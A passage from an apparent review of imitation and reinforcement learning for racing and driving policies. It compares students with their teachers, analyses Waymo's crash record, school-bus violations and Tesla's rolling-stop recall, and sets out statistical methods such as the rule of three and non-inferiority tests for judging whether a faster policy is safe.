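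The learned policy has no path to follow. At each step, its reward is

r = d_before − d_after − 0.01 · |ω|

where the two values of d are the distances to the centre of the next gate before and after the step, and ω is how fast the drone is rotating. A collision costs 10 points and finishing earns 10. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs for each method. Both simulations used 50 different starting positions.

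| Test | Tracking a trajectory | Following a path | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | No successful runs | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No successful runs | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Optimal control was faster than the learned policy in the simple simulator, where the physics most closely matched the controller's model, but it often failed even there. The fastest trajectory uses all the available motor power, which leaves none for correcting errors. In the realistic simulator and on the real drone, the learned policy was faster and more reliable.

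Song and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning had the advantage because it was a better optimizer or because it had a different goal. They first trained a policy to track the precomputed trajectory, as the controller does, and it was less accurate than the controller. Next, they kept the learning method fixed and changed only the goal. In the realistic simulator, the policy trained to track the trajectory failed, while the one rewarded for progress through the gates passed them all. It flew closer to the centre of each gate, which left more room for error. The advantage therefore came from optimizing the task directly.

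This is good evidence about the cause, but it doesn't establish that the learned policy is safer than every slower alternative. The policy failed in 15% of runs on the real drone. In earlier work on the same track, a controller following a trajectory that used less than full thrust had a 100% success rate and a lap time of 6.12 seconds. The learned policy was 0.77 seconds a lap faster but crashed more often. On a later, more powerful drone, a learned policy completed all 15 laps, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 18% per lap.

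A policy trained in the same way also recorded faster laps than the three champion pilots who raced Swift. An external camera system measured the drone's position almost perfectly, so it could fly closer to the edges of the gates than the pilots did. It would lose that advantage outside the flight arena.

### Learning from several flawed teachers

In *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) concluded that the teacher's performance sets the upper limit for pure imitation. They trained students on F1TENTH, a platform for racing cars at one-tenth scale. Their fastest teacher completed the course in 19.69 seconds. Three of the four imitation methods produced students that failed to finish when trained on this teacher, and the fourth produced a student that took 20.40 seconds.

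Having several teachers may raise that limit. Li, Müller and colleagues (2018) proposed selecting the best behaviour from several imperfect teachers, for driving and drone racing. *MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to overtaking in F1TENTH. The student drives until a teacher detects that it is entering a dangerous situation and takes over. Only the teacher's actions during these takeovers become training data.

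Because the teachers also make mistakes, the first step is to filter out unsafe demonstrations. The filter calculates h = d² − α², where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and α is a minimum safe distance, and then a safety score:

σ = h_next − (1 − γ) · h_now

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the car may approach the obstacle. If α is 0.42 m, γ is 0.5 and the distance shrinks from 1.0 m to 0.7 m in one step, then h falls from 0.82 to 0.31, and σ is 0.31 − 0.41 = −0.10. A negative score ends the run, even though the car is still more than the minimum distance away. The filter also deletes the preceding 70 steps, since the mistake probably began earlier.

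The second step resolves conflicts between teachers. If two laser scans are nearly the same but the teachers steered differently, the algorithm puts each demonstration's safety score and the car's speed on a common scale and adds them. The action with the highest total replaces the others. Because speed and safety have equal weight, a fast action can replace a safer one.

The student beat all five teachers, which were copies of a competition-winning planner that the researchers had programmed to reverse its steering with 50% probability.

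| Driver | Overtakes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 78.1% | 21.2% |
| Best teacher | 70.6% | 29.1% |
| Average of the five teachers | 64.9% | 34.8% |
| Worst teacher | 59.4% | 40.1% |

Each run ended when the car either overtook its opponent or crashed, so fewer collisions almost automatically meant more overtakes, and the two improvements are not independent. The test did not measure lap time, so it provides little evidence about speed.

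The filter seems to have contributed more than the conflict resolution. Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of about 45% over a student trained by one teacher without the filter, but only about 15% over one trained with it. Performance peaked after about 300 practice runs and then declined, perhaps because bad demonstrations got past the filter and accumulated. The teachers' errors were also artificial and random, the easiest kind to remove. Sun and colleagues give no result for the intact planner, so the student may only have recovered some of the skill they had taken away.

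### Outracing the teacher with a reward

*End2Race* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a more convincing comparison in the F1TENTH simulator. The teacher is a planner that uses a map of the track. It checks for obstacles only ahead of the car, so the car sometimes returns to the middle of the track before it has fully passed an opponent and sideswipes the other car. The teacher crashed in 77 of 720 demonstrations. The researchers removed these crashes from the data, cloned the teacher, then improved the clone with reinforcement learning.

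The reward is 0.01 for each metre of progress and −3 for a collision. A practice run lasts eight seconds, so a car driving at 8.7 m/s covers about 70 metres and receives a reward of about 0.7. The penalty for one collision is therefore more than four times the progress reward for a whole run at that speed.

The table gives averages for three tracks that the student had not trained on. The scripted opponents follow a fixed line at 40%, 60% or 80% of racing speed and never block. The reactive opponents steer towards the largest gap they detect.

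| Measure | Teacher | Clone | Reward-trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time, driving alone | 56.2 s | 54.6 s | 43.3 s |
| Overtakes, scripted opponents | 88.8% | 69.9% | 97.1% |
| Collisions, scripted opponents | 9.4% | 21.1% | 2.5% |
| Overtakes, reactive opponents | 59.6% | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| Collisions, reactive opponents | 6.1% | 9.0% | 8.3% |

The clone lapped slightly faster than its teacher but collided more than twice as often with scripted opponents, much like the CARLA students. After reward training, the final student was a Pareto improvement on its teacher against these opponents. It collided less often, and with 720 runs per track, chance can't explain the difference.

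The student's gain in speed was real, but much of it came from avoiding a restriction that applied only to the teacher. The researchers had limited the planner to 7.5 m/s because its controller became unstable at higher speeds. The student had no such controller and averaged more than 8.5 m/s.

Against reactive opponents, the student crashed in 8.3% of runs and the teacher in 6.1%, so the student would count as non-inferior only if the allowed increase in crash rate were at least 2.2 percentage points. But the teacher often couldn't catch the fastest opponents, which gave it fewer chances to crash. Both drivers had about one collision for every ten successful overtakes, so they were about equally safe per overtake. Qiao and colleagues have not yet raced the student on a real track.

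### Staying close to a professional's line

A reward-trained policy may become fast by driving in a way that no human would. Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, tried to prevent this for a practical reason: the carmaker Porsche wants simulated drivers that respond to changes in a racing car's setup as a professional would. Their policy starts by cloning professional drivers in a simulator. It then maximises progress on the condition that its average closeness to a human driving line stays above a set level. Closeness at each moment is

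exp(−α · d²)

where d is the distance from the line and α is a constant. If the policy strays too far, training automatically increases the weight on closeness. The policy also learns to predict its path over the next moments and receives reward for the predicted progress and closeness. The table gives the best lap times, averaged over training runs, with the average distance from the human line.

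| Training method | Track A | Track B | Track C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 67.21 s, 0.77 m | 67.46 s, 0.71 m | 69.91 s, 0.97 m |
| Progress and a fixed weight on closeness | 66.96 s, 0.45 m | 67.06 s, 0.27 m | 69.32 s, 0.73 m |
| Required closeness with prediction | 66.23 s, 0.29 m | 66.89 s, 0.24 m | 69.69 s, 0.30 m |

On all three tracks, the policy that had to stay close to the human line was faster than the one trained only for progress. Prediction accounts for part of the difference, but in a separate test without prediction, adding the closeness reward still cut the lap time from 66.71 to 66.53 seconds. Human examples evidently helped the policy find fast ways to drive. On track C, however, the policy with a fixed weight saved another 0.37 seconds by moving further from the human line. That is a large gap, since less than 0.2 seconds usually separates the top two drivers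 in qualifying, according to Ju and colleagues.

The researchers also compared one of the policy's laps with a professional driver's. At two places the human eased off the accelerator before braking, while the policy kept accelerating and gained time. The researchers regard easing off as a suboptimal response to disturbances on the track, but it could also have preserved a margin for error. The closeness measure can't show whether it did, because it covers only the car's position, and a policy could follow the human's line perfectly at a much more dangerous speed.

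The study gives no crash rates, and its main comparison of car setups leaves out laps that a safety comparison would need. The researchers generated 150 laps per setup and kept the best 100, partly to exclude laps in which the car had to recover from a mistake.

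## Deployed vehicles compared with human drivers

Driverless taxis have covered enough distance on public roads for researchers to compare them with human drivers on real injuries instead of simulated contacts. Researchers can't use this record to isolate the effect of any one training method, because the software combines training by imitation and by reward with handwritten rules and separate safety checks, and remote staff can advise it.

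These comparisons also use human drivers other than the vehicle's teachers. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has human specialists who drive its cars to train them, according to Briefly's *Driverless taxis are beginning to react like humans*. But it compares its crashes with those of all motorists in the same areas, who serve only as a reference. There is strong evidence that its cars are safer than those motorists, but the evidence that they are more efficient is mostly anecdotal.

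### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table includes every crash of each kind, regardless of fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
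|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts are approximate and were calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark, which are harder to estimate.

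Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its own cars use, excluding freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there. It also corrects injury crashes for under-reporting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police.

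That correction multiplies the human count by 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.47. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 696 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%, so under-reporting can't explain most of the difference. Waymo doesn't correct the counts of airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

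San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected injury crashes, so a large error in its human benchmark would distort the overall figure. Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Leaving San Francisco out still gives a reduction of about 73%.

The serious-injury figure is less certain than its size suggests, because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so the count could rise. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately, so it does not publish that comparison.

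The reduction also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. For pedestrians the figures are 7 and 93, and for cyclists 9 and 65. But in front-to-rear crashes between vehicles, Waymo had 88 where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%.

One possible explanation is that Waymo's cars rarely run into the car ahead but are hit from behind about as often as the average driver. The benchmark counts both cars in a two-car rear-end crash, so a car that never hit anyone but was hit at the average rate would have half as many of these crashes as the average driver, which is close to Waymo's figure. This remains a guess, because Waymo's summary doesn't separate crashes in which its car hit another from those in which it was hit. The summary also can't show whether hesitant braking by Waymo's cars causes some of the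 crashes.

### Checks by other researchers

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined 736 public-road crashes of vehicles with the automation switched on and judged only 22% serious enough to be police-reportable. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. With 64 crashes, chance alone gives a range of about 59% to 75% for that reduction. Waymo's website quotes the institute's research chief under the heading of research partners, but the institute sorted the crashes itself.

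Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers. Compared with people in the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of its advantage. Liability claims roughly measure fault as well as crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the comparison in collaboration with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS analysis.

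*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports automated-driving crashes to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types with the human mix, which requires no mileage figures. If the rate of one crash type falls by less than the overall crash rate, that type makes up a larger share of the remaining crashes. Front-to-rear crashes, for example, make up about 17% of the human benchmark's injury crashes but 48% of Waymo's. Comparing shares can show where a company is relatively weak, but not whether it crashes less than human drivers overall.

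Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, as Hawkins reported in The Verge. Their criticism is reasonable about roads, weather and the role of remote staff.

### Roads, weather and remote help

Freeways are the largest omission. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison, and several of its recent failures happened on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled its software over how it behaved around construction zones. The recall report filed with NHTSA describes restrictions on freeway driving, which Waymo began to lift on 25 June.

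In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said three of the company's cars had driven into restricted construction zones and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was controlling traffic. Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for how they respond to manual traffic control. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, though The Machine Record puts the number at 3,871. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a fix at the time of the recall.

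Avoiding freeways can also reduce the safety gain over a whole trip. Suppose a human driver covers eight miles of a ten-mile trip on a freeway, at an invented rate of one injury crash per million miles, and two on city streets, at the benchmark rate of 3.77. A million such trips would involve about 15.5 injury crashes. If a Waymo drove all ten miles on streets at 0.67 per million miles, a million trips would involve 6.7, a reduction of 57% instead of the 82% found by comparing street rates alone. The Waymo trips would probably also take longer.

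Weather may favour Waymo in this comparison because the company can keep its cars off dangerous roads, while the police records behind the human benchmark include people who drove through storms. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, but that applies equally to the human benchmark. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes an April 2026 recall over cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads but might not stop. Waymo added restrictions for bad weather on the day of the first incident.

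The human benchmark accounts for where Waymo's taxis drive but not for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so this omission could favour either Waymo or the human drivers, depending on when the taxis operate. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo has modelled an attentive, sober driver for its simulated tests, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

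A driverless car also has fewer people in it to injure, and it is empty between rides. Empty seats are unlikely to explain much of the reduction in injuries, because the reduction in airbag crashes is the same 82%, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

The effect of remote assistance is harder to separate out. When the software can't interpret a scene, it can get advice from a person in an office. The crash record therefore reflects the software and its human advisers together, and we can't tell from it how the software would do alone.

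### The missing trip times

Waymo's safety data cover 271 million miles but include no trip times or speeds, so they don't show whether the cars were also quick. Waymo's crash rate, 82% below the human rate, would be less impressive if each trip took twice as long.

Ordering a Waymo and a human-driven car for the same trip at the same moment would measure efficiency well, but measuring safety this way would take far more trips. Over 10,000 trips of five miles each, the human drivers could expect about 0.2 injury crashes at the benchmark rate. It would take about 5.3 million trips to expect even 100. Only the operators' own records are large enough to cover both efficiency and safety on the same trips.

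To compare travel times, researchers could match each Waymo trip with human ride-hailing trips that had the same start, destination and hour. The times should include waiting for the car and walking to or from it. One regular passenger complained to Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the cars sometimes stop across the street from the requested address, which adds a walk that the drive time leaves out. Ride-hailing drivers have already been used as a benchmark for safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* mentions a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised automated cars and driverless cars.

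### Making the cars more assertive

Waymo has deliberately made its cars less passive. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director there, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" and couldn't have expanded in San Francisco's busy traffic otherwise. The company believes passive cars disrupt traffic. The earlier cars waited for everyone at stop signs, and the passenger who complained about pick-up points had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car.

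Some of the new behaviour looks like a real gain in efficiency. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as human drivers do. Ludwick explains that the rule against crossing the line conflicts with the rule against obstructing traffic. The rulebook example of an obstacle in the lane involves the same choice. If the oncoming lane is clear, crossing the line saves time without making anyone worse off.

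Other examples are harder to defend. Bindley describes a Waymo that left a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. A pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was no longer in front of it. Another resident had heard about a Waymo rolling through a stop, although the company says it designs its cars to stop completely.

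These are anecdotes, and Ludwick would not comment on individual incidents. There is documentation that Waymo made its cars more assertive, but it is a guess that this caused the U-turn. The article also contains no measurements of time saved.

The crash figures don't show an obvious loss of safety. When Bindley wrote in December 2025, Waymo was reporting 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Hawkins gives 92% at about 170 million miles, and the figure through June 2026 is 95%. However, each figure is cumulative, so it combines results from old and new software. Serious crashes are also so rare that a moderate increase could go unnoticed. A better test would compare injury crashes per mile on the same streets before and after each software release, and record how hard other drivers had to brake.

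### The school-bus violations

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. In one Austin case, the car drove on while a student was still in the road, according to a letter from the school district quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

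Waymo described the cause of the early incidents in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had not caused such incidents until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

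The failure occurred because the software ranked one reasonable aim, clearing a path, above another, staying put for a school bus. Waymo's fix prevents that ranking. The documented cause is a side effect of making the vehicles more courteous to buses. The report mentions neither the campaign for assertive driving nor imitation of human drivers, although the assertive style and the bus violations both drew attention in late 2025.

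Waymo installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October. In November, Topka, head of the agency's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at certain times, as the Austin district had requested.

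The fix did not end the violations. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

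Human drivers did no better that morning. Three cars passed the bus before the Waymo requested help, a fourth passed before the answer came, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it. A policy trained on recordings of that street could have learned to pass the bus too. The software's caution was correct in this incident, but a person overruled it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. The agency says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, and it has not determined why. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency keeps the total confidential and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The wrong answer from Michigan explains one of the incidents after the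 fix, but no public information shows how many of the others have the same cause.

Crash rates don't include any of this because no car hit anyone, so a fleet can have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still break a law that protects children.

In a separate case, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to the company. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the Claims Journal report in November gave no outcome. The simulations included the same hidden-pedestrian problem. One crash can't establish whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly.

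### Tesla's rolling stops and traffic violations

Tesla provides a clearer example of a company deliberately copying an illegal human habit. It designed a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which a person must supervise, to let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if they detected no other road users nearby. In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update.

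The feature saved only about 1.3 seconds, plus any pause at the line, compared with braking from 5.6 mph to a standstill and speeding up again at 2 m/s² each way. By not stopping, the car also lost time in which it could have detected a cyclist it had missed.

In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the software's other settings. Customers can now choose how to balance speed and caution. To judge how that choice affects safety, researchers would need crash rates for each profile on similar roads and a record of how often the person supervising had to intervene.

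The same month, NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and changed lanes against the direction of traffic. 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of an article by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the software misread signals or did not stop fully for a red light.

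These reports show a danger, but they don't give a crash rate because they don't include the number of miles driven. They also don't show whether the software ran the lights to save time, to imitate people, or because it misread the signals, since all three would look the same from outside.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a separate petition, which alleges that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and began with four reported incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes. NHTSA will use it to decide whether to grant the petition, so the speeding is still an allegation.

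### Smoothing traffic on a real motorway

Automated cars can also save energy for the drivers around them. Kreidieh and colleagues simulated a few automated cars damping stop-and-go waves, and similar experiments have been run on real roads. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. In one experiment, people drove normally at first, and a wave of braking was visible after 93 seconds. One of the cars then adjusted its driving to damp the wave.

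*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the wave came back when that car returned to ordinary human driving. Because the control was switched on and off in the same traffic, this is good evidence that it caused the change. But the track had a single lane, and no car could join, leave or overtake.

The CIRCLES project tested the idea on Interstate 24 in Nashville, with 100 automated vehicles in ordinary traffic. *Control of multi-agent systems* calls it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway at the time. The researchers modified the cars' adaptive cruise control, which normally responds to the vehicle ahead, so that it also used estimates of traffic further down the road. The teacher in Kreidieh and colleagues' simulation received the same kind of information. Cameras on poles filmed the traffic from above.

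The project aimed to improve the energy efficiency of freeway traffic by at least 10%, which is a target rather than a measured saving. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the evaluation relies heavily on models that estimate energy use from how a vehicle moves. The researchers checked the models against real vehicles on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. Even with accurate models, researchers can't replay the same rush hour on an open road without the automated cars, so any estimate of the saving depends on how similar the comparison traffic is.

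Smoother traffic might also be safer, since drivers brake less, but a trial of this size could hardly show it. If 100 cars each drove 100 miles a day for a week, they would cover 70,000 miles. At Waymo's human benchmark rate for city streets, average drivers would have about 0.26 injury crashes over that distance, and freeways usually have fewer. A week without injury crashes would therefore be likely whether or not the new cruise control made driving safer.

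## What a teacher can and cannot establish about safety

Developers have to decide whether a new policy is safe enough to release before it has a crash record on public roads, and few policies will ever drive as far as Waymo's. The teacher is often the most convenient driver to compare a new policy with. This comparison is a good way to identify dangerous students, but it can't show by itself that a faster student is safe.

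### The case for the teacher

Training already requires a teacher, so testing the teacher as well takes little extra work. If the teacher is a program or a learned policy, it can drive exactly the same scenes as the student, so hard scenes affect both results. Comparisons between a fleet and police records don't control for the difficulty of the scenes in this way.

The teacher also sets a minimum standard for safety. Suppose a rule-based program already drives a shuttle bus with an acceptable safety record, and its developers want to replace it with a faster student. If the student crashes more often than the program, the developers can reject it without deciding how safe a shuttle bus ought to be.

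This argument works only if the teacher is acceptable, and some teachers, such as CARLA's rule-based planners, are not. A recorded human driver can't drive the scene again, and replaying the log is a poor substitute.

### Human corrections that come too late

Even a person who supervises a policy and takes the wheel when it errs can be an unreliable teacher, because people sometimes take over late or for no good reason.

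In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 11,162 cases in which drivers took over from a driving model in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The model plans six seconds ahead, and the simplest way to retrain it is to have it copy the path the car took over those six seconds. If the driver took over after two seconds, the path contains two seconds of the model's mistake and four seconds of correction, so the model learns to make the mistake before correcting it. If the takeover was unnecessary, the model learns to avoid a good manoeuvre, which could make it slower and no safer.

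The researchers therefore created alternative paths by starting the human's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the model's own plans. They ranked the alternatives with a second network, trained partly to give low scores to driving that led to a takeover. The best alternative replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored clearly higher. About a third of the paths in that window were replaced. The researchers then tested the retrained models on 587 closed-loop reconstructions of other takeovers. The table gives the success rates.

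| Model | All 587 scenarios | 245 cut-ins | 49 obstacles with oncoming traffic | 47 unprotected left turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 70.9% | 86.9% | 40.8% | 42.6% |
| Retrained on the recorded paths | 75.3% | 84.9% | 38.8% | 63.8% |
| Retrained on the corrected paths | 81.6% | 92.7% | 51.0% | 72.3% |

Copying the recorded paths helped overall, especially at left turns, but it succeeded in five fewer cut-in scenarios and one fewer obstacle scenario than the deployed model. Those differences may be chance. Correcting the paths led to 37 more successes than plain copying, which is more convincing evidence of a benefit. However, the checks Ren and colleagues list cover collisions and valid output, not progress, so the results don't show whether the better model was also faster.

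In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise a policy in a simple traffic simulator. Some supervisors waited to see whether the car would recover, some didn't react in time, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. A late correction shows the policy how to get out of a bad situation but not how to avoid one. To isolate the effect of delay, the researchers also trained a simulated walking robot on equal amounts of correction data from a programmed expert. The robot earned about 20% less reward with long delays than with short ones.

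Their solution is to ask supervisors afterwards to rate how late each takeover was on a scale from 1 to 4. If a patient supervisor took over during one stretch of driving and an equally or less patient one let another stretch pass, the first stretch was probably worse. From many such pairs, the method learns a score for how bad each action is. On a simulated motorway, 34% of the resulting policy's runs ended with the car crashed, off the road or on the wrong side, compared with 85% for a policy that only copied the corrections.

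The fastest policy in that test came from an older method that assumes prompt takeovers. It drove about 24% faster than the policy trained with the lateness ratings, but every run ended in one of those failures, and it covered only a seventh of the distance.

Late takeovers also make the number of takeovers, a common measure of safety, less reliable. Zhu and colleagues point out that people may come to trust an improving policy and so intervene later. The number can then fall because the supervisor waits longer, as well as because the policy drives better.

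### What agreement with the teacher leaves out

Because of the imitation gap, high agreement with even a perfect teacher may not show that the student is safe unless the test includes hazards that only the teacher can observe. Suppose one junction in 100 has such a hazard, and the teacher brakes only at those junctions. A test of 200 junctions has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.99²⁰⁰), and a student that never brakes would then agree with its teacher every time.

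A teacher's driving also gives no guidance in states the teacher never visits, such as a skid. DAgger supplies the teacher's advice in those states, but the advice may be untested. In NAVSIM's harder test, the teacher DriveRL stayed on the road less often than its student did when starting away from the human's path. Testers have to let the teacher drive on from such a state and record what happens to find out whether its advice there is good.

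The last problem, which arises only when a student does better than its teacher, is that agreement with the teacher does not show whether the student's departures are safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that two students each skip 50 of the teacher's stops at 1,000 junctions and otherwise match the teacher. The first skips only needless stops, while the second skips 45 needless stops and five that were for pedestrians. Both agree with the teacher 95% of the time and save the same number of stops, but the second endangers people at five junctions. A third student that copied every stop, including the needless ones, would have perfect agreement and save no stops.

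Agreement with the teacher therefore becomes less informative about safety as the student improves. Testers have to measure the consequences of each departure from the teacher's choices, either by counting crashes or by applying a safety standard that doesn't come from the teacher.

### What a test without collisions can rule out

If a policy crashes with probability p in each of n independent scenarios, its chance of finishing them all without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

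p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, holds because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

For the 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan's Val14 test, the bound is about 0.27% per scenario. A policy with no collisions in the test could still have a true rate as high as one crash per 373 scenarios. At 15 seconds per scenario, the test covers 4.7 hours of driving, and that rate would mean one crash every hour and a half. Val14's scenes are a selection, so this isn't a forecast for ordinary driving.

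The rule also assumes that the scenarios are independent. If ten scenes come from the same junction and a policy would pass or fail all ten together, they count as one. If all 1,118 scenes fall into such groups of ten, the bound rises to about 2.7%. Running the same scene 1,000 times adds no evidence if the policy and traffic behave identically each time.

### Testing for an acceptable loss of safety

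A small enough test will nearly always show no statistically significant difference between two crash rates, so this result doesn't establish that the drivers are equally safe, although researchers often conclude that it does. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the student isn't less safe than the teacher by more than the margin δ.

In this invented example, a teacher and a student drive the same 2,000 scenes.

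| | Student avoids a crash | Student crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher avoids a crash | 1,952 | 16 |
| Teacher crashes | 12 | 20 |

The student crashes in 36 scenes (1.8%) and the teacher in 32 (1.6%). Let b be the 16 scenes where only the student crashes and c the 12 where only the teacher does. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the increase in the crash rate is approximately

(b − c)/n + 1.645 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

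This gives a limit of 0.20 + 0.44 = 0.64 percentage points. If δ is 0.5 points, the student fails the test, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference between the two drivers. With ten times as many scenes and the same proportions, the limit falls to 0.34 points and the student passes.

Using the same scenes for both drivers makes the test more precise. If the teacher and the student had driven separate sets of 2,000 scenes with the same crash rates, the limit would have been 0.87 points. The formula is unreliable when b and c are very small. If neither driver crashes, it gives a limit of zero, which the rule of three shows to be wrong. Small counts therefore need an exact method.

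The margin δ has to be small compared with the teacher's own crash rate. Here, a student could crash over 60% more often than its teacher and still fall within a margin of one percentage point.

Losses within the margin also add up when a student becomes the next teacher. If the crash rate rises by 0.4 percentage points in each of five generations, every policy could pass a test against the one before it with a δ of 0.5, but the last would crash in 3.6% of scenes, compared with 1.6% for the original teacher. Developers can prevent this by also comparing every generation with the original teacher.

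### How far two drivers must go

Simulated contacts are frequent enough to count in a few thousand scenes, but serious crashes on real roads are not. Suppose two drivers are equally safe and researchers want an 80% chance of showing that one isn't worse than the other by more than a proportion m. Each driver must then have about

2 · ((1.645 + 0.842) / ln(1 + m))²

crashes. The table converts this into distance, using the human crash rates from Waymo's comparison.

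| Crashes counted | Rate per million miles | Largest increase allowed | Crashes needed per driver | Miles needed per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 20% | 372 | 99 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 20% | 372 | 1.8 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 50% | 75 | 360 million |
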